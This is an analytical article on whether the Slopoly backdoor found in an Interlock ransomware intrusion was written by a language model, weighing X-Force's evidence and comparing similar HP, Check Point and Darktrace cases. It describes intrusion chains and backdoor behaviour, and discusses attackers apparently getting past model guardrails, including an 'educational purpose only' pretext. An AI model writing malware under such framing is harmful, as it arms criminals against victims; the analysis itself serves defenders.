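# How IBM X-Force judged the Slopoly malware to be likely AI-generated

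## The ransomware attack in which Slopoly was found

On 12 March 2026 IBM X-Force, the threat intelligence and security arm of IBM, reported that a large language model (LLM) had probably written a malicious program found in a ransomware attack earlier that year. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code on request. X-Force named the program Slopoly. Golo Mühr, who reverse-engineers malware for IBM, calls it technically "mediocre at best" in *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*. It drew attention because the criminals using it had already carried out several major ransomware attacks and had better tools.

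Mühr describes Slopoly as "likely" AI-generated. X-Force based this judgement on features of the code, including its dense comments, and cites no record of anyone asking a model to write it.

### Interlock and Hive0163

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for unlocking them. Interlock is one such program, and most reporting also uses the name for the people behind it. *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and two other bodies, dates the first Interlock attacks to late September 2024. The attackers copy the victim's data before encrypting it, then threaten to publish it, so even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay. They choose targets opportunistically, mostly in North America and Europe. According to The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall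 zero-day weeks before disclosure*, they were behind the damaging 2025 attack on the city of St. Paul. The gang was still active well after the Slopoly report. RansomLook's *Interlock*, a tracking page, showed 123 posts on the gang's leak site by the end of August 2026. Those posts are the gang's own claims, so the count is only a rough guide to the number of victims.

X-Force uses a different name, Hive0163. Security companies often can't identify the people behind an attack, so they label groups of intrusions that share tools and habits. Hive0163 refers to a cluster of financially motivated attackers who deploy Interlock, though X-Force notes that they may deploy other ransomware too. The two names overlap heavily but have different definitions.

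It is less clear how tightly knit these people are. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare providers, describes Interlock in its *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) as a closed group, meaning that it doesn't rent its ransomware to other criminals as many gangs do. X-Force describes several shifting subclusters with access to the same private malware, suspected ties to the developers of other criminal tools, and a reported reliance on outside brokers who sell access to networks. Both descriptions can be true, but if X-Force is right about the subclusters, we can't tell from Hive0163's use of Slopoly who produced it or whether that person took part in the attack.

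### The intrusion, step by step

The attack began with ClickFix, a trick that gets victims to infect their own computers. A web page shows what looks like a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from bots. The page secretly copies a command to the visitor's clipboard, then tells the visitor to pass the test by opening the Windows "Run" box, pasting and pressing Enter. X-Force doesn't name the organisation whose employee did this.

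The pasted command was in PowerShell, a scripting language and command line that administrators use to automate tasks on Windows machines. It installed NodeSnake, a fairly small program whose main job is to fetch and start other malware. NodeSnake then downloaded InterlockRAT, a more capable program. This remote access trojan (RAT) gives the attackers a live command line on the infected machine and lets them route their own network traffic through that machine. X-Force had seen both programs before and treats them as parts of one framework, with versions in PowerShell, PHP, C/C++, Java and JavaScript.

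The attackers used this foothold to put Slopoly on a server. They also brought in two ordinary utilities common in ransomware cases: Advanced IP Scanner, which maps the machines on a network, and AzCopy, which copies files to Microsoft's cloud storage. CISA lists AzCopy among the tools Interlock attackers use to steal data. The attackers brought in the Interlock ransomware last. Slopoly came late in the attack, and they used it to keep access to the server for more than a week.

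So the attackers already had working access by other means when Slopoly arrived. Mühr infers that they were probably testing it under real conditions, as in a "live-fire exercise". Slopoly may also, or instead, have been a spare, since ransomware crews routinely keep several ways into a network in case defenders find one. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls*, also from March 2026, describes this same group doing so. Amazon's researchers found a badly secured server holding Interlock's tools, including the same backdoor in both JavaScript and Java. The group was also installing ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote desktop product, alongside its own malware, which the researchers interpreted as a precaution against losing access.

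Amazon's findings also show that the group depended little on Slopoly. Interlock was exploiting a critical flaw in Cisco's firewall management software from 26 January 2026, more than five weeks before Cisco disclosed it. Attackers who can do that have technical skill, so if someone did use an LLM to write a simple script, they may have wanted to save time rather than make up for a lack of ability. Mühr similarly says that AI-written malware in general mainly changes how long an attack takes to develop and carry out.

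### What Slopoly does

Slopoly is a backdoor, malware that lets an attacker send commands to an infected machine. It fetches the commands from the attacker's command-and-control (C2) server and sends back the results.

When it starts, Slopoly collects the machine's public IP address and name, the current user, and whether the script is running with administrator rights. It sends this information to the C2 server every 30 seconds, so the operators know they can still reach the machine. Every 50 seconds it checks for a new command. If there is one, Slopoly runs it through the Windows command prompt and sends back the output. It also writes a detailed log of its activity to a file on the infected machine. A scheduled Windows task named "Runtime Broker" keeps the backdoor in place. A genuine Windows process has the same name, so the task looks harmless in a list.

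The third function, running any command the server supplies, is enough to cause serious damage. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, another reverse engineer at X-Force, told the trade publication IT Brew that even a simple PowerShell backdoor can let an attacker steal data, download more malware and move to other machines in the network.

It is unknown whether the attackers used Slopoly for any of this, because X-Force could not recover the commands they ran. SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks* goes further than the evidence when it credits the week of access with "facilitating significant data exfiltration". Hive0163 usually steals data, and AzCopy was present in the intrusion, but X-Force published nothing that ties any data theft to Slopoly rather than to the other backdoors.

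Slopoly is a script, a program distributed as readable text, so anyone who opens the file can read its comments and variable names. Most ransomware, including Interlock, is instead distributed as a compiled program. Compiling translates the source code into machine code, which removes the comments and usually most of the names. Some of the signs of AI authorship that X-Force cites, especially the comments and variable names, would probably not have survived compiling. Logging and error handling would have, since they are part of what the program does. Mühr expects LLM-written malware to be much harder to recognise in compiled form.

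The script probably came from a builder, a tool that produces copies of a malware program with different settings. It contains a timestamp and a set of fixed values, such as a session identifier, the server's address and the two time intervals, which look as if a builder filled them in. X-Force did not recover the builder or publish any analysis of the software on the C2 server. Its report shows only the server's login page, in a screenshot credited to a user of the social network X. The full system therefore probably had at least three parts (the script on the victim's machine, the server software and the builder), and X-Force had the code only for the script. A model might have written all three parts, or it might have written only the script, with a person responsible for the rest.

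### Three kinds of AI involvement

Headlines use "AI malware" to mean very different things. *AI-generated malware* is malicious software whose code an LLM mostly wrote. *AI-assisted malware* is malicious software that a person wrote with some help from an LLM, such as fixing errors or writing a routine or two. *AI-integrated malware* calls an LLM while it runs, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

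HONESTCUE is an example of AI-integrated malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the program sends a prompt to Google's Gemini model over the internet, receives source code in reply, then compiles that code in the infected computer's memory and runs it. That code downloads and launches further malware. An analyst can see that such a program uses AI without having to argue from its style, because the file contains the prompt and the call to the model.

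Slopoly has no such feature. It runs like any other backdoor, and a human-written script with the same functions would send the same messages at the same intervals. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." This holds for AI-generated malware, but is less true of HONESTCUE. Watching Slopoly run therefore reveals little about who wrote it, so most of the evidence has to come from the text of the script or from traces of how someone made it.

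AI-generated code is harder to distinguish from AI-assisted code, because the difference depends on how much of the work the model did, and a finished file doesn't record that. A person could have asked a model for the whole script in one request and changed only the server address, or written a rough version and had a model tidy it up and add comments. The Hacker News, a security news site, calls Slopoly "AI-generated" at the top of its article and "AI-assisted" near the end, apparently without intending a distinction. X-Force makes the stronger claim that an LLM developed the script.

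Security researchers also use other terms for AI-related malware inconsistently. Mühr classes Slopoly as "AI-driven malware development", in which the AI does the programming. Check Point Research, the research arm of another security company, uses "AI-Driven malware" for programs whose behaviour depends on a model's output while they run, which is nearly the opposite. Unit 42's "AI-enabled" is broader than either. Its collection of 405 samples ranged from ransomware that uses an LLM to cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 appeared on the customer machines that Unit 42 monitors, and the rest were largely demonstrations, security tests and brand abuse. The monitoring data stop in June 2025, so they can't show how common such malware had become by the time of the Slopoly attack. But they may explain why X-Force thought one mediocre script was worth a report,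 since it came from a real intrusion by an established group, unlike most of what had been labelled "AI malware" before then.

Researchers have also described attacks that AI carried out in part or in full. *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) covers JADEPUFFER, an attack that researchers described as run entirely by an LLM. *3AM Hits European Schools*, published in November 2026 by Marius Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, describes a ransomware operation split between a person at a keyboard and an AI agent. X-Force reported nothing like this in the Slopoly intrusion and claimed only that one script was likely AI-generated.

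### Who wrote it, which model, which group

The X-Force report makes separate claims about whether a person or an LLM wrote Slopoly (the authorship judgement), which LLM it was, and which group used the malware. These claims rest on different evidence, and X-Force is more confident in some than in others.

X-Force's wording varies slightly in how firmly it attributes Slopoly to AI. It mostly calls the malware "likely AI-generated", but in one place it says the analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM, and elsewhere Mühr writes of "AI-generated malware such as Slopoly" with no qualifier. IT Brew's article also opens without a qualifier. X-Force never says what probability "likely" stands for. Amazon's researchers, by contrast, gave a confidence of 75–80% when they inferred from the hours of Interlock's activity that the attackers were in the UTC+3 time zone.

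X-Force could not identify the model. Mühr adds that the quality of the script suggests a "less advanced" one. This rules out few models, because a strong model can also produce mediocre code if the request is vague or the user stops at the first version that works.

Slopoly's link to Hive0163 is better supported than the judgment that the script was likely AI-generated. The link depends very little on how Slopoly is written, and would stand even if a person had written all of it. X-Force describes the script as part of a new framework, so there was no earlier Slopoly case to compare it with. X-Force instead identified the group because the same intrusion included NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the Interlock ransomware, all of which it already associated with Hive0163. Amazon's researchers similarly tied their server to Interlock using the ransom note, the negotiation site and the gang's system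 of victim identifiers.

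## Slopoly: the code traits X-Force cited and what it inferred from them

IBM X-Force makes its case for AI authorship in one paragraph, which lists six code traits. It groups four as "similarities with typical AI-generated software": extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables. The fifth is a function called Jitter that the script never uses. The sixth, which Mühr calls "another strong indicator", is a description in the comments, "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", which is partly false because Slopoly can't change its own code. The name Slopoly seems to combine "polymorphic" with "slop", slang for careless AI output. A segment on the research in the IBM podcast episode *Perplexity Comet, agentic blabbering, and the shift-left failure* has "AI slop" in its title.

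A trait is evidence of AI authorship only if it appears more often in LLM-written malware than in human-written malware. X-Force gives no figures for how often the traits appear in either, so the best available check is to find the most likely human explanation for each trait and see how well it fits Interlock's other tools.

### Comments and variable names

Comments are notes in source code that the computer ignores. Variables are named values that a program stores, and an accurate name shows what the value is for. LLMs probably write many comments and accurate variable names because they were trained on public code and tutorials, where explanation is common, and because a chat assistant usually writes for someone who has to understand the answer.

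Lindsay Kaye, vice-president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that malicious scripts that look AI-written to her have a comment describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. This is good practice in ordinary software, but Kaye considers it "not something a malware author would do". She also says that not all code with these features comes from an LLM, and that to her knowledge she has not reverse engineered any fully AI-written malware in her current job. She may therefore not have known where the scripts she describes came from.

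Malware authors have a reason to avoid readable code, since it helps defenders. Most malicious PowerShell is obfuscated, or scrambled to make it hard to read, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *Undetected PowerShell Backdoor Disguised as a Profile File* notes that this usually gets it past more antivirus products. But developers normally obfuscate code last, by running a tool over a readable version, because scrambled code is hard to debug. A readable script on a victim's server therefore shows that somebody skipped obfuscation, but it is much weaker evidence of who wrote the script.

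Interlock usually obfuscates its malware. IBM X-Force's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem*, a longer study that Mühr published in June 2026, had to deobfuscate NodeSnake's code to show how it checks incoming data. AWS also found the group's JavaScript backdoor obfuscated. Slopoly's code, by contrast, was left readable, which fits a user who deployed a model's output unchanged. It would also fit a new developer, or an early version that nobody had yet prepared for regular use.

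The group has also simplified code on purpose. According to IBM X-Force's June study, the latest versions of JunkFiction, a downloader that is another of the group's custom tools, dropped their original obfuscation and became much simpler, "likely for evasion purposes". Heavy obfuscation can itself look suspicious to security software. Plain code from this group therefore isn't always a sign of carelessness, although avoiding detection would explain the plainness better than it would explain extensive comments.

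A likelier human reason for the comments is that several people work on the group's tools and may need to explain their code to one another. The June study found so much overlap between NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and a third backdoor, Supper, that X-Force suspects a shared codebase or common developers. Supper also circulates among a somewhat larger set of operators. It is unknown whether these developers comment their code, because compiling or obfuscating a program normally removes comments.

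X-Force calls Slopoly's comments "extensive" but doesn't say how many there are, how they are formatted or whether they explain things any programmer would find obvious. It also doesn't mention emojis. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher at the security company Expel, found emojis the most revealing sign of AI in code from a state-backed hacking group and said he could identify the exact model from that code. Slopoly's apparent lack of emojis proves little, since plenty of AI-written code has none, but it leaves X-Force with a more general sign, extensive comments, which human programmers also write.

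### Logging and error handling

Slopoly's log file rolls over at 1 MB, which normally means that the program sets the full file aside, or overwrites it, and starts again. This is standard in business software, where administrators need logs to diagnose problems but don't want them to fill the disk. An LLM that has learned from such software may add the feature to a backdoor without being asked. Kaye told Zorz that log messages with uniform structure and good grammar can point to an LLM even in compiled programs, where the comments are gone. X-Force quotes none of Slopoly's log messages, so readers can't check them for these traits.

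Slopoly keeps a detailed log on the victim's server, which is a liability for an attacker. AWS found that Interlock's JavaScript backdoor suppresses its own debugging output, and that the group's script for setting up relay servers wipes their logs every five minutes. Slopoly's logging is more interesting because it looks out of character for the group.

But a human developer could also have had good reason to include the logging. X-Force thinks the group was testing Slopoly during the attack, and a developer testing a new program wants a record of what it does. The more likely it is that this was a live test, the less the logging adds to the case for AI authorship.

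X-Force does not explain why it could not recover the commands the attackers ran, even though Slopoly kept a detailed log. The attackers may have deleted the log, Slopoly may not have recorded commands in it, or the entries may have been overwritten. Slopoly sent a heartbeat every 30 seconds and requested commands every 50, so it contacted its server about 4,600 times a day. If each contact added one 100-character line, which is only a guess at the format, the log would reach 1 MB in a little over two days, and Slopoly was in use for more than a week.

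Error handling is the weakest of the six traits as evidence of an LLM, because any backdoor meant to run unattended needs code that deals with failures, such as a server that doesn't answer. NodeSnake has error handling too. IBM X-Force's June study describes an "Invalid version decrypt" message that appears when incoming data fails a check. Slopoly's error handling would suggest an LLM only if it were unusual, for example if it guarded against failures that can't happen, and X-Force doesn't describe anything like that.

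NodeSnake is an imperfect example of human-written code because its developers could have had help from a chatbot. Researchers first identified it in January 2025, when chatbots that could program were already widely used. X-Force doesn't describe it as AI-generated, but doesn't rule this out.

These four general traits are closer to one observation, that Slopoly follows textbook practice, than to four separate pieces of evidence, because they can all have the same cause. A person trained in commercial programming would tend to write comments, clear names, logs and error handling together, as would someone who copied from a well-kept public project. Kaye told Zorz that example code from the internet still appears in malware, and that it can get there by hand or through an LLM.

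### The unused Jitter function

In command-and-control software, jitter is random variation in the time between contacts with the server. Without it, a backdoor set to make contact every 30 seconds creates a regular pattern in network traffic that defenders can look for. Slopoly has a jitter function but never uses it.

Mühr suggests that the function "may have been the result of iterative LLM-assisted development". In that scenario, somebody asks a model for a script and then keeps asking for changes. The model eventually rewrites the code that used the function but leaves the function in place. An LLM could also leave an unused function after a single request. Many C2 programs include jitter, so a model might write a jitter function but never call it.

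People often leave unused code behind too. A programmer may plan a feature and not finish it, or switch it off while testing because fixed intervals are easier to follow in a log. The programmer may also have copied the function along with other code. In its June study of the group's established malware, IBM X-Force marks one InterlockRAT command and one Supper command "Not implemented", and warns that other Supper commands may be missing from some versions. These are commands without code rather than code that nothing uses, but they show that unfinished parts are normal in backdoors this group relies on.

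The jitter function may also be unused because a jitter option was turned off in the builder. The builder already fills in Slopoly's two time intervals, and a jitter setting would naturally go beside them. But such an option is usually turned off by setting it to zero, and the script would then still call the function. It would be a little odd for a builder to remove the call and keep the function.

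Even if the function is a leftover from work with an LLM, it doesn't show how much of the work the LLM did. A person could have deleted the call from a script that a model wrote, or a model could have added the function to a script that a person wrote. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a PowerShell script, used in another attack, with a plainer trace of repeated requests: the script's title ends with "FULLY FIXED". The features that X-Force published for Slopoly include no such wording.

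### The word "polymorphic"

Slopoly is not polymorphic, although its description says it is. Polymorphic malware rewrites its own code so that antivirus software can't recognise it by a fixed pattern. The rest of the description is accurate, because Slopoly is the client of a C2 system and the attackers used it for persistence, or continued access.

An LLM could easily produce this mismatch. If a user asks for a polymorphic client, a model may call the script polymorphic in a comment even if the code isn't, and it won't detect the error if it doesn't test its work. Mühr regards such exaggeration as typical, writing that Slopoly is presented as more advanced than it is "in AI-generated software fashion".

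On this reading, the model may have only repeated the false word from the user's request. The word would still be evidence that a model was involved, since a person writing the code would be more likely to know that the feature was missing, but it would be weaker evidence that the model was exaggerating.

If a human developer chose the word "polymorphic", the obvious explanation is boasting, since a developer might use it loosely to sell a tool or impress colleagues. Hutchins told Scholes that polymorphic malware has existed for decades and that criminals can buy working tools for it on underground markets, so buyers and anyone writing for them would know the word.

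Interlock's more experienced developers are unlikely to have called Slopoly polymorphic as a boast. According to IBM X-Force's June study, the JunkFiction loader, which hides other malware from security software, splits its code into small pieces and scatters them among junk functions. Its developers would know that a fixed PowerShell script isn't polymorphic, and would have little reason to tell colleagues it was. But X-Force also describes Hive0163 as several shifting subclusters, so a less skilled member could have written Slopoly without help from JunkFiction's developers.

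The description might also refer to the builder. Mühr himself raises the possibility that the builder gives each new copy different settings and function names, as malware builders commonly do. AWS found that Interlock had altered most of the scripts and programs it sent to different targets, so that tools with the same function had different file hashes, the fingerprints that security software uses to recognise known files. Someone used to working this way might loosely call the whole system polymorphic.

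This explanation has two problems. The description applies "polymorphic" to the client, which doesn't change itself. Also, the copy that X-Force recovered has accurate variable names and a function that X-Force calls Jitter, so the builder doesn't seem to have scrambled many names in that copy. A second copy from the same builder would help a great deal. If its function names were different, "polymorphic" would be a loose but understandable description, but if only the settings were different, the word would look much more like a mistake or a boast.

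A program can also contain the name of a feature it lacks for reasons unrelated to an LLM having written it. Unit 42 describes malware designed to request the name of an evasion technique from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and only write the answer to a log file. If the request fails, the program uses a default name that its author chose, "Random Delay".

X-Force is right to give the word "polymorphic" more weight than the general traits. Good programmers also write clear comments and handle errors, but they don't usually describe a program as having a feature it plainly lacks. The strongest alternative explanation is the builder, which X-Force never recovered.

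### Inferences that assume an LLM wrote the script

X-Force also draws conclusions about the model, its safeguards, how someone developed the script and why the attackers used it. Most of these conclusions depend on AI having written the script.

| Inference | What X-Force bases it on | Does it assume AI authorship? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "less advanced" model wrote Slopoly | The script's mediocre quality | Yes |
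| The attackers got past any guardrails | Variable names that reveal a malicious purpose | Yes |
| The Jitter function is left over from repeated prompting | The script never uses the function | Yes |
| The group was trying Slopoly out in a live attack | Slopoly arrived late, alongside other backdoors | No |

The first three can't strengthen the case for AI authorship because each assumes it. The unused function is the easiest to count twice as evidence. It is weak evidence for an LLM if LLMs leave unused functions more often than people do. Explaining it by repeated prompting adds nothing to that evidence, because the explanation already assumes an LLM was used.

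#### A "less advanced" model

X-Force infers from the script's mediocre quality that a weak model produced it. But Ramos-Beauchamp, an X-Force analyst, told IT Brew that the mediocrity was "likely temporary", and expected such scripts to improve both as models improve and as attackers get better at prompting them. Slopoly's quality could therefore reflect poor prompting rather than a weak model.

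Hutchins told Scholes in April 2026 that he had used AI to write malware, first as the experienced developer he is and then as a beginner would. The beginner's approach tended to produce malware that didn't work. A moderately skilled approach produced working malware, but it relied on very common techniques, which antivirus software is most likely to catch. As an expert, Hutchins could work a little faster than usual. He doesn't say which models he used or how many attempts he made, so this is only an informed account. Still, it shows that the user makes a large difference to the quality of the malware.

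Slopoly resembles the middle case because it worked but used no advanced techniques. If Hutchins's experience is typical, whoever asked for it probably either knew enough to get a functioning backdoor or used a model good enough to make up for what they didn't know. Neither possibility especially suggests a weak model.

The task was also easy. Anna Pham, an analyst at the security company Huntress, told IT Brew in March 2026 that generative AI could write scripts effectively, but attackers still had to tune it a lot to produce complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust. A strong model has few chances to outperform a weaker one when writing a simple PowerShell backdoor. If the request doesn't mention obfuscation or evasion, any model may produce a script without them.

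The false description and the unused function better support X-Force's view because they are defects rather than missing optional features, and a strong model would probably produce fewer defects. But a careless user could cause both by asking for something "polymorphic" and accepting the result, then asking for fixed intervals without checking for leftover code.

X-Force's expectations about which AI tools criminals use may also have influenced its judgment. Mühr writes that most will rely on free and anonymous AI services or on models they run themselves, while well-resourced groups may pay for access or use stolen credentials. Interlock fits better among the well-resourced groups. Criminals also use leading commercial tools. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. This doesn't identify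 Slopoly's model, but it makes it less safe to assume that the model was weak.

#### Guardrails

Guardrails are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. X-Force concluded from Slopoly's variable names that the model "intended to design the script for a malicious purpose", and so "any model guardrails, if present, were successfully circumvented".

This inference requires not only that an LLM wrote the script, but also that the names came from the model or were at least visible to it. A person could have changed them afterwards. X-Force doesn't list the names it means. The example message it published does call the infected computer a "bot", a word criminals commonly use for machines under their control, so the general claim about purpose is plausible. It is harder to tell when the malicious wording was added to the script.

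The words "if present" also matter, because the model may have had no guardrails to circumvent. Anyone can download certain models and run them on their own hardware, and some of these have weak safeguards or none. A model with guardrails might also have failed to recognise the request as harmful, so the attackers wouldn't have needed any special effort to get past them. X-Force's evidence doesn't show which of these happened, but its suggestion that the model was less advanced makes weak or absent guardrails more plausible.

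CIO Dive stated this more strongly, reporting that X-Force's analysis had "revealed" that the hackers' instructions got past whatever restrictions the model had. It presented reports like X-Force's as examples of AI companies' continuing failure to stop their models from helping criminals. Slopoly is evidence of such a failure only if the model came from a company whose safeguards should have stopped the request, and X-Force doesn't know where the model came from.

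#### A trial in a live attack

The idea that the group was testing Slopoly doesn't depend on AI having written it, because attackers might try out any new tool this way. X-Force writes in its summary that the late deployment "could indicate" a live exercise, but drops the "could" in its fuller discussion.

The main alternative to a test is that Slopoly was a spare way into the server, but the script's features make a test slightly more likely. A spare backdoor should attract as little attention as possible. Slopoly contacted its command server at fixed intervals and kept a detailed log, which would be more useful to someone watching how it behaved. However, it stayed in use for more than a week, which is a long time for a test when someone could check its basic functions within minutes.

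There is also little sign that the group adopted Slopoly afterwards. IBM X-Force's June study never mentions it. The study describes the early-2026 infection as leading to NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the Interlock ransomware, and its list of notable files from servers that Hive0163 probably ran doesn't include Slopoly. The group may therefore have tried the tool and then dropped it. But X-Force says the list is incomplete, and the group could have rewritten Slopoly so thoroughly that nobody connected the new version with the old one.

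Mühr treats the trial as a sign that major ransomware groups are willing to adopt AI-generated malware, and cites similar observations in a Unit 42 incident report. His conclusion depends on the judgements that the group was testing Slopoly and that an LLM wrote it.

### What X-Force recovered and what it published

All six traits come from the one script X-Force analysed, which it describes as apparently the client part of a C2 framework. In the heading above its analysis, however, X-Force applies the finding to the whole framework, calling Slopoly "a likely LLM-generated C2 framework", a term that would also include the server software and the builder.

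The client and the server have to use the same message format, so whoever designed one had to know about the other. That is some reason to suspect a common origin, but a person could have written the server first and asked a model for a matching client.

X-Force's claim about speed has even less support in the script. Mühr presents Slopoly as proof that attackers with an LLM can now build a whole framework much faster than before. This is plausible, but X-Force has no record of how long Slopoly took to develop. The timestamp that the builder probably inserted would at best show when it produced that copy.

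Outside researchers have even less evidence. X-Force uploaded only a redacted copy of the script to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products and shares them with researchers, and the picture of the code in its report is also a redacted excerpt. X-Force may have had good reasons for this, such as protecting the victim, but it doesn't say what it removed, so outsiders can't be sure how many comments and names the original had. The published file hash is also for the redacted version and would not match an original copy of Slopoly on another machine.

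X-Force also does not describe any test of its method. It could have applied the same six criteria to PowerShell malware from before LLMs were in common use, to see how often human-written scripts meet them. It could also have asked several models for comparable harmless scripts and checked how often unused functions and exaggerated descriptions appeared. Without such tests, the phrase "typical AI-generated software" rests on the analysts' experience. That experience may well be good, since X-Force's reverse engineers read a lot of malware. But they would rarely learn for certain whether an LLM had written a given script, so they would have few chances to discover their mistakes.

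X-Force's later statements don't add to the evidence. Ramos-Beauchamp's comments to IT Brew are about what Slopoly could do and how such scripts may develop. The June study mentions AI-generated malware only in its conclusion, where Mühr writes that it has made malware much cheaper to develop, although SOC Prime's 16 June summary of the study, *Interlock and Rhysida* (2026), has "AI in the Ransomware Ecosystem" in its title.

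Other coverage repeats X-Force's findings with varying degrees of caution. The Hacker News reports signs that someone developed Slopoly "with the help of" an LLM, which would allow for a human author. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), omits "likely" and states that Slopoly enabled data theft. The entry's summary is itself labeled as AI-generated. None of these accounts independently examines the script, although researchers with access to the redacted copy on VirusTotal could at least count the remaining comments and check whether anything calls the Jitter function.

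## Other malicious scripts judged by their style: HP, Check Point, Darktrace and Huntress

X-Force is one of several security teams that have read a malicious script and concluded that an LLM wrote it. Four other cases, one from 2024 and three from 2026, are similar enough to Slopoly to compare. None of these teams had a record of anyone prompting a model, so they too relied almost entirely on the text of the script. But some of the scripts contained remarks that look like leftovers from a conversation with a chatbot, which X-Force doesn't report finding in Slopoly.

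### Comments on every line

HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) describes a French email attachment, posing as an invoice, that the company's software caught in early June 2024. The attachment was a web page containing an encrypted archive, and the analysts had to guess the password to open it. Inside was a file written in VBScript, an older Windows scripting language. It set up a second script, in JavaScript, and the chain ended with AsyncRAT, a remote access trojan. AsyncRAT is open source, so the attacker only had to supply a way of delivering it.

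HP's analysts were surprised to find both scripts unobfuscated, with comments describing each line, even simple ones. They also cited the scripts' structure and the names of functions and variables, but offered no evidence beyond style. They thought it "highly likely that the attacker used GenAI [generative AI] to develop these scripts". Their summary uses the looser phrase "with the help of GenAI", which could still apply if a person did much of the work. The press release from HP (2024) uses "believed" instead of "highly likely".

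Comments on every simple line are a more specific sign of AI than the "extensive" comments X-Force reports, because working programmers seldom explain obvious lines. However, a beginner who had copied from a tutorial could leave the same comments. The press release also mentions "native language" names for functions and variables, presumably French, since the campaign targeted French speakers. A model prompted in French would probably choose French names, but a French-speaking programmer might too, so the names are very weak evidence of AI.

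HP's analysts also reasoned that attackers want their code to be hard to understand. Many do, but readable malicious scripts may be less unusual than this suggests. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) collected 830 malicious PowerShell scripts and checked them with a tool that flags a script if even one line shows signs of obfuscation. It flagged only 25% of them. The share in real attacks could be much higher, because the collection isn't a fair sample of those attacks. It includes published code from security-testing frameworks and leaves out scripts longer than about 250 lines.

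The attacker in HP's case had also hidden the scripts in an encrypted archive, so there was less reason to scramble the code.

### A comment addressed to the user

The next case is much closer to Slopoly because it also involves a PowerShell backdoor. Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (January 2026) covers a campaign by KONNI, a hacking group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2014. The group used fake project documents to target software developers, particularly those working with blockchain. Its backdoor reported to a server and ran whatever PowerShell code the server returned.

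The analysts first noticed an "unusually polished structure", with an opening description of what the script does and a separate section for each task. They then wrote that clean structure and comments "alone are not sufficient to attribute AI origins". This concession matters because HP's case rested mostly on structure and comments, and four of X-Force's six traits can be explained by general good practice.

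The analysts found it "far more telling" that a comment beside a fixed value in the code read "your permanent project UUID". A UUID is a long identifier that is meant to be unique. The backdoor uses this one to ensure that only one copy of itself runs on a machine, and the value is the same in every sample from the campaign. Chatbots often annotate code this way because the person who asked for it needs to know what each setting is for.

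The comment is useful as evidence because the word "your" implies that one party wrote the code for another to use. A programmer working alone has no reason to address a user, and would be more likely to write "project ID" than "your permanent project UUID". A human could still have written the comment if KONNI's developers supply tools to separate operators and write notes for them. The line may also have come from a tutorial, since Check Point Research says that such comments are common in tutorials as well as in AI-produced scripts.

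The comment is better evidence that a model was involved than that the model wrote the whole backdoor. A person could have written most of the script and pasted in a model's answer to one question, such as how to stop two copies from running at once. Check Point Research makes both claims. Its detailed analysis says the script "strongly indicates AI-assisted development", while its list of key findings calls the backdoor "AI-generated" without a qualifier. A later Check Point Research summary also refers to "AI-generated PowerShell backdoors". The opening description and the consistent layout make a larger role for the model more likely, but the analysts considered these traits insufficient on their own.

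The opening description may also be partly wrong. It refers to sending system information by HTTP GET, a type of web request, every 13 minutes. According to the analysis, the backdoor sends a POST request, another type, and asks for commands at random intervals. These could be separate functions, and the analysts don't mention the difference. If the description is out of date, it would resemble the false word "polymorphic" in Slopoly, though people also forget to update comments.

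Unlike HP's scripts and Slopoly, the KONNI backdoor was heavily obfuscated. Its comments survived, apparently because the obfuscation encoded the whole script and rebuilt the original text when the script ran. So attackers sometimes obfuscate code that looks AI-written.

In the same campaign, the file that installs the backdoor tries to start OneDriveUpdater.exe, a program missing from the package. The analysts found an October 2025 version of the attack that included this program, so they explained the instruction as a remnant of that version and didn't treat it as a sign of AI. Slopoly's unused Jitter function may well also be left over from an earlier version, but X-Force had no earlier version to compare.

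### A disclaimer and a detector score

*AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, February 2026) describes a Python script from a honeypot, a machine that researchers deliberately expose to attract attacks. The honeypot belonged to the security company Darktrace, where Bill and Jones worked. The script searched for servers with React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used web software, and exploited it to install a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. The attacker's mining account showed 91 active machines and total earnings of about £5.

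Bill and Jones call the script "fully AI-generated" in their introduction and conclude that "a single prompting session" was enough to produce it. They base the judgement on the thorough comments throughout the script, a disclaimer at the top and a result from an AI-text detector.

The disclaimer, "Educational/Research Purpose Only", is weak evidence of AI because people who publish code for exploiting security flaws have attached similar disclaimers for many years. It is even weaker evidence of how the attacker obtained the script. Bill and Jones suggest that the attacker probably got past a model's safeguards by presenting the request as educational, in which case the phrase would be left over from that request. But a model could also reproduce such a disclaimer from its training data without being given that pretext, and an attacker could have copied the line along with someone else's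 code.

The code that Bill and Jones published contains a more interesting comment, which they don't discuss. It labels one function the "ACTUAL EXPLOIT METHOD" and adds, also in capitals, that nobody should modify it. The user may have had a working version of the exploit and told the model to leave it alone while changing other parts. Coding assistants sometimes break working code, so the instruction would be sensible, and a model might well copy it into a comment.

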